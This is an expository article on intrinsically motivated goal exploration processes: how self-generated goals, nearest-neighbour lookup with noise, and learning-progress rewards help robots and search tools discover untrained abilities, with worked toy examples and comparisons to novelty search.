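# Intrinsically motivated goal exploration and the discovery of abilities that were never trained

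## What an untrained ability is and why one would search for it without a reward

Intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes (IMGEPs) are search methods that generate their own goals. Such a method picks an outcome, runs an experiment meant to produce it, stores the result and picks again. No outside reward steers the choice. Roboticists developed these methods around 2010, drawing on models of infant curiosity, so that a robot could learn what its body can do. Since about 2019, researchers have also applied them to systems such as simulated patterns, oil droplets and models of gene networks. The search often finds behaviour that nobody designed or asked for.

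### Abilities nobody selected for

Engineers give a learning machine most of its abilities in one of two ways. In training by examples, they supply many inputs with the right outputs and adjust the machine's internal numbers until its outputs match. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the machine acts, a formula scores the result, and the adjustments make high-scoring actions more frequent. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes a robot meant to push a ball forward as fast as possible. Its reward is proportional to the ball's forward speed, and is zero when the ball stays still. The robot learns by combining hill-climbing (small changes to its current controller in whatever direction raises the reward) with random trials.

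Both procedures check only what the examples or the score cover, but the internal changes that bring a good score also have effects that the training doesn't measure. For example, a language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Translation is not part of that objective, yet a model trained on text in several languages can usually translate between them. Natural selection has similar by-products. Human brains took roughly their present form long before writing existed, so selection for reading cannot have shaped them, yet most people can learn to read.

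Some systems were neither trained nor selected. Lenia, for example, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its value from the values of its neighbours. Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, reported more than 400 "species" of moving, self-maintaining pattern in this system and sorted them into 18 families. These patterns follow from the update rule, but the rule doesn't describe them, so people had to search for them.

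An untrained ability is something a system can do even though no reward, examples or selection pressure targeted it. "Ability" is meant loosely here, while "competence" refers only to abilities that separate tests have shown to hold up under changed conditions.

### The vocabulary, on a child and a toy

Bonawitz and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, gave preschool children a toy they had never seen. MIT News, in *Don’t show, don’t tell?*, describes it as a tangle of coloured tubes with four functions. Pulling a yellow tube made a squeak, pressing a button lit up a blue tube, touching a pad played musical notes, and a black tube held a mirror that showed the child's face reversed.

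A child alone with this toy is an *explorer*, meaning whoever or whatever chooses which experiments to run. The toy is the *subject system*, whose behaviour the explorer investigates. A pull or a press is an *intervention*, and the resulting squeak or light is the *outcome*. The *history* is the child's memory of every intervention and outcome so far. Suppose the child wants the light and pulls the yellow tube. The *target goal* was light and the *reached state* is a squeak, so the attempt has failed. But the history now includes a way to make the toy squeak, and the child can use it whenever they want a squeak later.

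To compare outcomes, the explorer needs a short description of each, such as how loud and how bright the toy became. This description is the *behaviour descriptor*, and the range of descriptor values from which the explorer draws its targets is the *goal space*. An explorer whose descriptor covered only loudness and brightness could find the mirror by chance but could never target it. Most interventions produce no new outcome. Shaking the toy, tapping it and turning it over all leave it dark and silent. This *redundancy*, where very many interventions share one outcome, is the main obstacle to finding things by chance.

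The same words fit the four kinds of subject system that recur in work on untrained abilities.

| Subject system | Where it comes from | Typical intervention | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | engineers build it | a sequence of motor commands | movement of the hand and of nearby objects |
| Simulated pattern | a fixed rule generates it | the starting image and the settings of the rule | a series of images as the pattern grows or dies |
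| Gene network (genes and proteins that raise or lower one another's activity) | evolution; researchers mostly explore it as a set of equations | the starting level of each molecule | the levels over time and where they settle |
| Language model | training on text, then usually by reward | a prompt | the text that the model produces |

### Why leave the reward out

The experiment with the toy suggests that an assigned purpose can narrow a search. Bonawitz and colleagues tested 85 children. Some heard the experimenter say "This is how my toy works" and watched her demonstrate the squeak twice. Others saw an interrupted lesson, a squeak that seemed accidental, or no demonstration at all. Many of the children who received the full lesson found no further function, while those in the other groups found one or two on average. Laura Schulz, one of the researchers, told MIT News that she considers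 this rational, because a child who trusts the teacher infers that there is probably nothing more to find.

The effect seems narrower than it first looked. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, Zsoldos and Király (2025) tested 148 preschoolers on a new four-function toy. Children who watched a demonstration and heard that this was how to play tried 4.4 different kinds of action on average, against 5.8 to 6.2 in the three other experimental groups. Children in one of those groups had discovered a function on their own before hearing the same sentence, and they explored about as widely as children who never heard it. The demonstration group also discovered fewer further functions (0.7 against 1.0 to 1.3), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for making two comparisons.

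A machine's reward is a formula for recognising success, so whoever writes it must already have the ability in mind. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) raises this problem with earlier automated searches of cellular automata, which optimised towards a pattern or rule that somebody had specified. Finding unforeseen patterns still depended on people tuning the settings by hand and judging by eye what looked interesting.

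Even when a goal is easy to name, rewarding progress toward it may not lead a learner there. Oudeyer imagines a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. The obvious reward is for reducing the distance between hand and sweets, but this encourages the baby to crawl to the foot of the cupboard and stretch, which will never work. Oudeyer calls such a reward deceptive because each local improvement leads away from the real solution, which is to fetch a chair and climb it. The baby cannot yet stand and sees chairs as obstacles. It would do better to forget the sweets, play for some months, and come back able to walk, push furniture and climb.

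Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, built a robotic version of this problem. A humanoid robot sat in front of a joystick that controlled a toy crane, which could push a ball beyond the robot's reach. Almost every random arm movement misses the joystick, so a reward for moving the ball would stay at zero for a prohibitively long time, and hill-climbing cannot make progress while every score is zero. Instead of assigning this task, the experimenters let the robot set its own goals for its hand, the joystick, the crane and the ball. It favoured whichever goals it was currently getting better at. Practice with the hand led to accidental contact with the joystick, practice with the joystick moved the crane, and within a few hours the robot had learned to move the ball.

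In the journal version of the paper, published under the same title, Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) compared robots and simulated agents that explored many objects with agents confined to the one object of interest. Those that explored many objects learned to control that object far more efficiently than the confined agents, and about as efficiently as agents on a curriculum that experts had designed by hand. This advantage depends on an environment where easy skills happen to be stepping stones to hard ones, as they were here with the hand, joystick and crane. Where a reward rises smoothly all the way to the target, ordinary hill-climbing works and exploring other objects helps little.

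### Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation

The term "intrinsically motivated" comes from psychology. Roboticists had been using it loosely, and in 2008 Oudeyer and Kaplan tried to define it precisely in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* They start with the psychologists Ryan and Deci's definition, in which people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for the satisfaction of the activity itself, and extrinsically motivated when they do it to get a separate result.

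The robotics literature often confused intrinsic motivation with internal motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan separate the two using the example of a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by the parents has an extrinsic motive with an external source. A child who works because good marks may one day lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. A child who works because the maths problem is as enjoyable as a video game has an intrinsic motive.

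The phrase "for its own sake" is hard to apply to a machine, and Oudeyer and Kaplan concede that a definition based on separate results can become circular. They therefore turn to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who had observed in the 1960s that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity all depend on comparing pieces of information. They define a motivation as intrinsic if interest depends primarily on such comparisons, whatever the information is about. By this definition, a drive to seek surprising situations is intrinsic, but a drive to seek food is not. Nor is a robot's drive to keep its battery full, even though the robot reads the battery level inside its own body. A rough test is to relabel all the sensors, which leaves a novelty score unchanged but makes a battery score meaningless.

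In an algorithm, intrinsic motivation is implemented as an *intrinsic reward*, a number that the algorithm computes from its own history, such as how different the latest outcome is from all earlier ones. In this field, "without a reward" means without an external reward. "Motivated" does not imply that the algorithm wants or enjoys anything.

### From infant curiosity to a tool of discovery

Computational models of infant curiosity multiplied in the 2000s, and most of them focused on prediction. The robot learned to predict the consequences of its actions, and some early designs sent it wherever its predictions were worst. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, pointed out that such a robot might keep running into a wall indefinitely, because it can never quite predict the bounce. They instead rewarded learning progress, meaning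 improvement in prediction. Their robot, on a baby's play mat with objects around it, began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

A robot of this kind may still spend its time on trivial variations, such as learning ten ways to push a ball forwards when it could be learning to push the ball in ten directions (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration for Active Motor Learning in Robots*). Baranes and Oudeyer instead let the robot choose an effect first and then look for movements that produce it. On a simulated arm, this could be much faster than trying out joint movements directly. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (Baranes and Oudeyer, 2013) extended the method to a four-legged walker and to an arm with a fishing rod. *Recode*,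 a programming notebook on the technique, traces the idea to a 2007 paper by Oudeyer and Kaplan and names Rolf and colleagues (2011) among the others who put it into practice. Psychologists and roboticists still separate the two forms of curiosity. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) calls them knowledge-based exploration, which improves a model of the world, and competence-based or "autotelic" exploration, in which the learner invents goals and pursues them.

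Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer turned these robot experiments into a general framework in 2017. They defined a goal as any function that scores an experiment, so the explorer can score each stored experiment against any goal it generates later. The framework does not require a robot. Reinke and colleagues applied it to Lenia, with starting images in place of motor commands and finished patterns in place of effects, and Grizou and colleagues ran a simple version of the loop on real oil droplets. Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues applied the framework to models of gene networks in *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025).

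### Revealing an ability and creating one

The move from robots to gene networks changed what a successful search means. Etcheverry and colleagues varied the conditions under which each network ran but left its structure and wiring alone. Given the same starting levels, a network would have done the same thing in the first experiment as in the hundredth, so the search revealed an ability the network already had. In the robot experiments, the data also improved a policy, the part of the robot that selects movements to suit a goal, so the search created an ability.

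To tell whether the search found an existing ability or created a new one, an experimenter can set aside a copy of the subject system before the search begins and later try the successful intervention on it. If the intervention works on the copy too, the ability existed before the search, and if it works only on the system that went through the search, the search created the ability.

Whether the search revealed an ability or created one depends on what counts as the system. If the motor commands that finally moved the ball were sent to an identical arm, in the same position, that had never moved, the ball should still move. For the arm alone, then, the search revealed an ability that was already there. But a fresh robot asked to move the ball to the left has no record of which commands to send. The experienced robot can look them up in its history, so the ability is new to the whole robot,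 arm and memory together.

The distinction between trained and untrained abilities is less clear when a system retains traces of earlier experiments. Etcheverry and colleagues mention work on training chemical pathways with repeated pulses of a stimulus, and a network with that kind of memory could change during exploration. Explorers can guard against this by resetting the system before each run. The search in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025), for example, starts every run of a given system from the same initial state.

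Resetting a language model is easy because its internal numbers stay fixed while it answers. Finding a prompt that brings out a skill is therefore *elicitation*, which means discovering conditions under which a system shows an ability it already has. Further training on self-set goals, by contrast, changes the numbers and can add an ability. A long prompt full of worked examples is harder to classify. It passes the copy test, since any copy of the model would respond in the same way, but the prompt may have supplied part of what the model needs. The test then shows that the model could already learn the skill from examples, but not whether it had the skill without them.

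## How a goal exploration process works, step by step

A child tries to make a toy light up, makes it squeak instead, and remembers what caused the squeak. This is one round of goal exploration. An intrinsically motivated goal exploration process (IMGEP) repeats such rounds thousands of times. The 2017 framework of Forestier and colleagues describes each round mathematically.

### The formal framework

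Every experiment starts in a *context* c, a list of numbers describing the situation before the explorer acts. For a wheeled robot in a room with a ball, c holds the position and speed of both. The explorer then chooses θ, a list of numbers that determines the intervention. Forestier and colleagues call these numbers policy parameters, because in a robot they set the controller that produces the motor commands. The experiment runs for a limited time and produces a trajectory τ, the full record of states and actions. From τ the explorer computes the outcome o, a much shorter list of measurements. In this framework o is short enough to compare with other outcomes, so it also serves as the behaviour descriptor.

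A goal is a point p in the goal space, and each p has its own scoring rule R(p, c, θ, o), which returns a high number if the experiment came close to achieving that goal. In the simplest case, p is a target outcome and the score is minus the distance between the target and the result, R = −‖p − o‖. An exact match scores 0, and any other result scores below 0.

A scoring rule can also combine several requirements. In one example from the 2017 paper, the wheeled robot measures how far and in which direction the ball moved (d₁), the smallest distance to the walls during the run (d₂) and the energy used (d₃). A goal consists of a target displacement d_g and two weights, α and β, and the score is

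R = α·exp(−‖d_g − d₁‖²) + β·d₂ + (1 − α − β)·exp(−d₃²).

With α = 0 and β = 1, the goal is to stay away from the walls. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, moving the ball as specified and saving energy each get half the weight, and the walls don't matter. Drawing a goal at random therefore means drawing a reward function at random.

All this assumes that the explorer can compute R for any p once an experiment is over. A standard reinforcement learner can't do this. As Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, it receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the reward function. An IMGEP has the function, so it can rescore old records without rerunning the experiments. The assumption fails if the score has to come from outside, for example from a person who rates each attempt at a particular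 task.

The explorer uses its experiments to build a rule Π(θ | p, c) that returns suitable parameters for any goal in any context. Forestier and colleagues call this rule a meta-policy. Roboticists also call it an inverse model, since it runs from the desired effect back to the action, while a forward model runs from the action to its effect. The loss of the meta-policy is

L(Π) = −E[R(p, c, θ, o)],

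which is minus the average score when an examiner draws the goals and contexts, Π supplies θ and the experiment supplies o. The explorer doesn't know which goals the examiner will draw, so it cannot minimise L directly. Forestier and colleagues use diversity as a proxy. They divide the outcome space into cells and count the cells that the explorer has reached, reasoning that a memory of varied outcomes contains a fair answer to most goals. A search of a cellular automaton usually has no examiner, and there diversity is itself the aim.

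### The loop

The simplest meta-policy is a memory of past trials. The procedure below is the one Forestier and colleagues ran on their robot, except that it doesn't specify how goals are chosen.

```
history H ← empty
repeat a fixed number of times:
    draw θ at random, run it, measure o, add (c, θ, o) to H
repeat until the budget is spent:
    observe the context c
    with probability 0.1:
        draw θ at random
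    otherwise:
        draw a goal p from the goal space
        find the stored trial (c′, θ′, o′) with the smallest
            R(p, c′, θ′, o′)² + ‖c − c′‖²
        θ ← θ′ + random noise
    run θ, measure o, add (c, θ, o) to H
```

R is the negative of a distance, so its square is the squared distance between the old outcome and the new goal. The second term penalises trials that began in a different situation. In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, every run begins from the same state, so this term disappears and the explorer picks the trial whose outcome was nearest to the goal.

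The noise makes the new trial different from the old one. Forestier and colleagues drew the noise for each of 32 parameters from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance 0.05. Each parameter ranged from −1 to 1, so the standard deviation was about 0.22, or a ninth of the range.

The first trials have to be random because the explorer cannot look up a nearest trial in an empty memory. *From exploration to control* (2019) notes the same requirement for any method that consults an inverse model to act. Some random trials may also help later. *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) tested a robot learning what it could do with the objects around it. With random actions only, the robot discovered new kinds of interaction at a high rate but took longer to master them. When it pursued goals whenever it could, it discovered far fewer, mostly early on.

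Adding noise evenly to all the parameters can destroy what made the old trial useful. Suppose an arm has to grasp a stick before it can move a toy. A random change to the early part of the movement will often make the hand miss the stick, and the trial then gives no information about the toy. In the 2022 version of their paper, Forestier and colleagues describe a remedy they call stepping-stone preserving mutation. The explorer finds the moment in the stored trial when the target object began to move, keeps the parameters that govern the movement before then, and adds noise only to the later ones.

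The full architecture also has a second loop, which runs alongside the first and trains a slower model, such as a neural network, on everything in the history. Exploration needs a memory that updates quickly, and precision matters less because even an inaccurate attempt adds to coverage. The slower model provides the precision needed later, when somebody asks for a particular outcome. In their own experiments, Forestier and colleagues replaced this model with the same nearest-neighbour lookup used for exploration, without the noise.

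### Missed goals and impossible goals

As with the child's squeak, a failed attempt at one goal can help with another. If the wheeled robot tries to push the ball right but pushes it left, that trial will score near the top when the explorer rescores its history for the goal of pushing the ball left. Useful feedback on any one goal may be very rare, but every trial produces some outcome and so gives the explorer information about goals near that outcome. Forestier and colleagues call this "hindsight learning".

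The choice of goals still matters because a trial gives more information about some goals than others. If the explorer had picked θ for a different goal, the trial would probably have given more information about that goal.

Impossible goals do little harm for the same reason. Forestier and colleagues give the example of a target displacement of (100, 100) for a ball that can only move inside a 10 by 10 square. With nearest-neighbour lookup, the explorer retrieves the trial that brought the ball closest to that target, varies it and adds the result to memory, leaving earlier results intact. The attempt fails, but it starts from the edge of what the robot has managed so far and may extend that range. The explorer can therefore choose goals without first checking whether they are achievable.

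Impossible goals still use up trials, however. If most of the goal space is out of reach, the explorer will retrieve the same few extreme trials for most goals and neglect everything in between. One precaution, used in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, is to draw goals only from the smallest box that contains all the outcomes found so far. The box grows when the explorer finds an outcome outside it. More sophisticated ways of choosing goals waste even fewer trials.

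### A toy system with one parameter

The main reason to search by goals is redundancy: many different interventions can produce the same outcome. Redundancy also makes the inverse model hard to learn directly. Baranes and Oudeyer argue that an explorer can ignore most of these interventions, because it needs to learn only enough of the forward model to reach each outcome in at least one way. The space of outcomes also often has far fewer dimensions than the space of motor commands.

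We can quantify the advantage using a system with one parameter, θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and one numerical outcome, z. If θ is below 0.9, then z = 0. From 0.9 upwards, z = 10(θ − 0.9), so z rises from 0 to 1 over the last tenth of θ's range. We divide the range of z into ten equal bins and count how many trials it takes to get at least one result in each.

The lowest bin fills almost at once. Each of the nine upper bins corresponds to an interval of θ 0.01 wide, so a random draw hits any given one with probability 0.01. The first of them takes 100/9 draws on average to fill, the next 100/8, and so on up to 100 for the last. Filling all nine takes an average of 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9), or about 283 draws.

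A goal explorer on the same system first draws θ at random until one trial gives a z above 0, which takes ten draws on average. After that, it draws a goal uniformly between 0 and 1, retrieves the stored trial with the nearest z (choosing at random among ties), and adds noise to its θ, drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. If the new θ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the trial produces nothing but still counts. The table shows an invented run.

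| Trial | Goal | Retrieved θ (its z) | Noise | New θ | Resulting z | New upper bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | random start | – | – | 0.370, 0.820, 0.150 | 0 | – |
| 4 | random start | – | – | 0.943 | 0.43 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.943 (0.43) | +0.024 | 0.967 | 0.67 | 0.6–0.7 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.967 (0.67) | −0.051 | 0.916 | 0.16 | 0.1–0.2 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.916 (0.16) | +0.012 | 0.928 | 0.28 | 0.2–0.3 |
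| 8 | 0.05 | 0.370 (0) | −0.060 | 0.310 | 0 | – |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.967 (0.67) | +0.071 | 1.038 | out of range | – |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.967 (0.67) | +0.021 | 0.988 | 0.88 | 0.8–0.9 |

Trial 6 misses badly, reaching 0.16 when the goal was 0.90. But that result fills a new bin, and in trial 7 it is the nearest result in memory to a goal of 0.22. After ten trials, the run has filled five of the nine upper bins, while ten random draws would fill fewer than one on average. The run was lucky to find the ramp as early as the fourth trial.

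Noise of up to 0.1 in either direction can reach the whole ramp from any point on it. The noise interval is 0.2 wide and each bin takes up 0.01 of it, so each upper bin has a 0.05 chance of being reached on every trial that starts from the ramp, five times its chance under random sampling. When a goal lies closer to 0 than to any positive result, the explorer returns to the flat part, as in trial 8, but this becomes rarer as the low bins fill. Allowing for this, the explorer should need an average of about 58 further trials after the ten random ones, or roughly 70 in all, a quarter of what random sampling needs.

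The gain comes from drawing goals evenly in z even though the interventions are spread unevenly over it. The useless trials in memory all sit at z = 0, so the explorer returns to them only for goals near 0, however many there are. If it varied stored trials picked at random, it would usually pick a useless one. With perfect aim at uniformly drawn goals, each trial would have a 0.1 chance of landing in any given bin, and reaching all the bins would take about 28 trials. The noise accounts for most of the gap between 28 and 70. Smaller noise would improve the aim, but at 0.001 each new trial could shift θ by at most a tenth of a bin, and progress would be very slow. With noise as large as 1, it would hardly matter which trial the explorer started from.

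Goals don't help find the ramp, because until a trial produces a positive z, all the stored outcomes tie at 0 and every goal retrieves an arbitrary trial. In this example, the initial random trials find the ramp quickly because it covers a tenth of the range. If a system had six parameters and each had to fall in the right tenth of its range, only one random draw in a million would succeed.

Two simulated systems in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* show a similar contrast: Gray-Scott, a model of two chemicals that react and diffuse, and Lenia. Random settings produced a uniform image in 90.8% of Gray-Scott runs but only 19.0% of Lenia runs. The researchers also measured how often random sampling and plain goal exploration happened to produce images with 60% to 70% of their pixels active. Goal exploration raised that share nearly eightfold in Gray-Scott, from 0.68%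 to 5.35%, but only from 8.33% to 11.7% in Lenia.

Goal exploration also took longer per trial, so its gain in Gray-Scott was smaller per second, at about 3.5 times as many such images. The two systems differ in more than redundancy, since the search varied two parameters in Gray-Scott and 41 in Lenia, and the researchers expect goal exploration to do better on Lenia in longer runs. Even so, the result fits the toy example, in which the method gains most when most interventions have the same uninteresting effect.

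### When rare outcomes have no neighbours

We can change the toy system by cutting the range of θ into 10,000 slivers, each 0.0001 wide, and shuffling them into a random order. Each sliver keeps its outcome. As many settings lead to each bin as before, so random sampling still needs about 283 draws.

Goal exploration loses its whole advantage. Noise of up to 0.1 either way reaches about 2,000 slivers, and around 20 of them lead to any given upper bin, no matter where the explorer starts, so the chance of hitting that bin is back to 0.01. The explorer needs about 283 trials, or slightly more because some fall outside the range. Reducing the noise doesn't help, because a shift much smaller than a sliver mostly reproduces the old outcome, and a shift larger than a sliver lands on an unrelated one. A combination lock behaves the same way, because a number with one wrong digit fails to open it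 just as a number with every digit wrong does.

The method therefore depends on similar interventions tending to have similar outcomes. Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Selection-Expansion*, call this property smoothness and identify several things that break it. If θ holds the weights of a neural network, too large a change can produce a very different controller. Even a small change in behaviour can grow over many time steps. Obstacles can make outcomes change abruptly, because one path may clear the end of a wall while a nearly identical path runs into it.

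Chenu and colleagues suggest that if smoothness fails badly enough, varying old trials should be no better than drawing new ones at random, as in the shuffled pack. They also tested a milder case, in which a simulated agent had to get through a small maze but could not sense the walls. Goal exploration still covered more of the maze than random sampling. Real systems probably fall between the ramp and the shuffled pack. An explorer can find out where by varying a few stored trials and checking how far the outcomes move.

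### Novelty search and quality-diversity search

Two related families of methods also look for variety. Novelty search came out of evolutionary computing, where a program keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them and selects among the results. It has no goals, and *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) notes that it ignores the objective of the problem at hand. It gives each candidate a novelty score, which is the average distance from its outcome o to the k nearest outcomes μ₁, …, μₖ in an archive of earlier ones:

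N(o) = (1/k) · Σ dist(o, μᵢ).

Chenu and colleagues show that novelty search and goal exploration are closely related. Both select a stored trial and vary it, but they select differently. In the version of novelty search the researchers studied, a trial's chance of selection is proportional to its novelty score. In goal exploration with goals sampled uniformly, the chance is proportional to the size of the region of goal space closer to that trial's outcome than to any other trial's outcome.

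After trial 4 of the toy run, the outcomes in memory are three zeros and 0.43. Every goal above 0.215 retrieves the trial that reached 0.43, so that trial has a 78.5% chance of being selected. Novelty search with k = 2 would select it every time, because each of the other trials has two neighbours with the same outcome and therefore scores 0. In practice, the two methods select the same trials when the outcomes bordering the largest unexplored regions are also the most isolated.

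Novelty search also discards candidates, keeping only the most novel members of the combined old and new population after each round. It adds about a tenth of the new candidates, chosen at random, to the archive it uses for scoring. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) describes a similar procedure and adds that novelty search explores very well provided the behaviour space is well designed, a condition that also applies to goal exploration.

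Chenu and colleagues compared the two methods on two tasks. In one, a simulated arm with four joints threw a projectile, and the outcome was the point where it landed. Small changes in θ gave small changes in the landing point. Goal exploration spread in all directions and soon found the limits of the arm's range, while novelty search spent many rounds filling in the centre.

In the maze, novelty search and goal exploration progressed at about the same rate for roughly 500 rounds. Novelty search then pulled ahead, covering the whole maze after about 2,500 rounds, by which point goal exploration had reached 90% of it. Varying a controller that had got past the first wall often produced one that got stuck there. Novelty search discarded those failures and kept working from the most advanced controllers, while goal exploration kept everything and continued to select controllers from regions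 it had already explored well. The researchers attribute the difference to the filtering and suggest adding a compatible filter to goal exploration. However, a discarded trial is no longer available if a later goal calls for it.

Quality-diversity search adds a measure of performance, looking for many different behaviours and a good example of each. In *Model-Based Quality-Diversity Search for Efficient Robot Learning* (2020), the program selects parents in proportion to their novelty and compares each new skill with its nearest neighbour in the collection. It adds the new skill if the two differ by more than a set threshold. Otherwise, the new skill replaces the old one only if it performs better. MAP-Elites, another quality-diversity method, divides the behaviour space into cells and keeps the best performer in each.

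Forestier and colleagues' 2022 framework treats quality-diversity search as a special case of goal exploration, in which every goal has the form "make one feature as large as possible while another stays within a given region". One such goal is to move as fast as possible with a particular pattern of leg movements.

Quality-diversity search also reuses solutions across goals. An altered copy of one cell's best performer may land in another cell and replace the best performer there. *AI-GAs* (2019) calls this "goal switching" and describes it as essential to these algorithms' success.

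The measure of quality matters for untrained abilities because someone has to supply it. In the toy system, every setting of θ below 0.9 gives z = 0, and goal exploration does not rank these settings. Suppose a researcher scores smaller values of θ higher because they use less energy. A quality-diversity search would then keep replacing its entry for the lowest bin with smaller values of θ, and that part of the search would follow an external reward. If the researcher scored all settings equally, only the search for variety would remain, and the method would differ from goal exploration mainly in how it selects parents and how many trials it keeps.

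### Keeping a memory or training a policy

In the loop above, the explorer keeps whole trials and looks them up. Colas and colleagues call this the population-based version and distinguish it from a newer one, in which the explorer uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to pursue whatever goal it receives. This network, called a *goal-conditioned policy*, takes in the current state and the goal at each step and outputs the next action.

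In the newer version, each goal consists of a compact code, which the network receives as input, and a function that measures progress towards the goal. The code may be a position, an image or a sentence such as "find a red object or a wooden one". The agent generates a goal, acts, scores itself with the progress function, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the training method can learn from old data, the agent can still reuse results across goals by rescoring a stored sequence of steps as an attempt at another goal.

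Many systems have a goal-conditioned policy but are not IMGEPs. Colas and colleagues class a system as externally motivated if engineers choose its goals and supply its rewards, even if its network and training method are identical to those of an IMGEP. Having the agent generate its own goals is often enough to turn such a system into an IMGEP.

The memory version needs little computing power. Forestier and colleagues ran the lookup and the control of their robots on two Raspberry Pi 3s, small computers popular with hobbyists. A new trial can be reused as soon as it enters the history, with no training in between. According to Colas and colleagues, however, these methods often generalise poorly, cannot use the large computing clusters that train neural networks, and struggle with raw images unless someone first reduces the images to a few measurements. *From exploration to control* also criticises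 methods that build inverse models for settling on one way to reach each goal, which leaves a robot without an alternative if that way is blocked.

A trained policy can combine what it learned from many trials and produce a sequence of actions that appears in none of them. It can also adjust its next action if the ball rolls off course, whereas a stored θ that encodes a fixed arm movement will run to its end. But training usually takes many more trials, and the result is harder to inspect. Each entry in a memory records one intervention and its outcome, but nobody can read a list of reachable outcomes from a network's weights.

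The copy test for whether an ability existed before the search is also simpler with a memory than with a trained policy, because a researcher can apply any stored θ to the untouched copy in the same context. A trained policy needs two tests. The first replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment to check whether the outcome was already available. The second gives the same goal to a copy of the network saved before training to check whether the policy could already reach it.

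## How the explorer decides which goals are worth pursuing

The goal exploration loop works with any rule for choosing goals. The simplest is uniform sampling, which makes every point in the goal space equally likely. This is reasonable when most goals are achievable and about equally hard. But a robot at a table full of objects may be unable to move some of them, may already control others perfectly, and may have time for only a few thousand trials. It can use an intrinsic reward, a score computed from its own history, to decide which goals to try.

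### Uniform sampling, novelty, prediction error and learning progress

Sampling goals uniformly requires no measurements, so nothing in the environment can skew the choice of goals. *Curiosity and Metacognition* classes this as undirected exploration, which treats all learning situations as equally interesting. But the explorer wastes some of its trials on goals from which it learns nothing.

A *novelty* reward favours outcomes unlike those in the history. It can be the average distance from an outcome to its nearest neighbours in the history, as in novelty search. It can also be 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the outcome has already occurred, so the reward is 1 for the first occurrence and 0.1 for the hundredth.

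A *prediction-error* reward requires a forward model, which the explorer uses to predict the outcome of each intervention. The explorer then favours the kinds of intervention it predicts worst. As Baranes and Oudeyer point out, rules like this often work well if the whole world is learnable within the time available and equally noisy everywhere, because large errors then show where there is most to learn. In an ordinary room, however, some things depend on causes that a robot's sensors don't detect. Its errors in predicting them never shrink, so the rule can keep it experimenting with them indefinitely.

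*Learning progress* is the rate at which the explorer improves. For a group k of similar goals, let Cₖ(t) be the explorer's competence around trial t, meaning the average score of its recent attempts. Learning progress over n trials is then

LPₖ(t) = Cₖ(t) − Cₖ(t − n).

If the explorer always reaches a goal, or always fails by the same margin, its competence is flat and its learning progress is zero.

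Learning progress can be knowledge-based, meaning how fast the explorer's prediction errors shrink, or competence-based, meaning how fast its attempts get closer to its goals. These measures can differ sharply. For example, a robot may learn to predict perfectly that a bolted-down block will stay where it is and still have no control over it.

### Noise and impossible goals in numbers

Objects that move at random and objects that cannot move are the hard cases for any intrinsic reward. Suppose a robot can choose among four things, each on a track one unit long: its own hand, which it already controls well; a slider it is learning to move; a toy cat that wanders at random; and a block bolted to the middle of its track. The robot tries the same 100 evenly spaced target positions for each object in two rounds, some time apart. The goal error is the average distance between the target and the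 object's final position. The prediction error is the average distance between the final position and the position the robot expected. The error values are invented, but those for the cat and the block are close to what the geometry implies.

| Object | Prediction error | Goal error, round 1 | Goal error, round 2 | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Slider | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
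| Wandering cat | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Bolted block | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The robot now divides its next trials among the objects in proportion to one of these scores.

| Rule | Hand | Slider | Cat | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Prediction error | 5% | 27% | 68% | 0% |
| Goal error in round 2 | 3% | 20% | 43% | 34% |
| Learning progress | 6% | 83% | 11% | 0% |

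A robot that follows prediction error spends two thirds of its trials watching the cat. If it practises whatever it does worst, it spends more than three quarters on the cat and the block. If it follows novelty, it also favours the cat for as long as the cat keeps turning up in new places. On a short track the cat soon runs out of new places, but if the outcome is the cat's whole path, it will almost never repeat, so the robot keeps watching. The robot spends most of its trials on the slider only if it follows learning progress. Once it has mastered the slider, its progress there falls towards zero and it moves on to whatever it has begun to learn next.

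The cat's score of 0.02 is luck. With 100 targets, chance typically shifts the difference between two rounds by about 0.03 in either direction. With ten targets, the shift would be about 0.1, which is not far below the slider's real score of 0.15. A reliable estimate of learning progress therefore takes many attempts, which use up part of the budget the estimate is meant to save.

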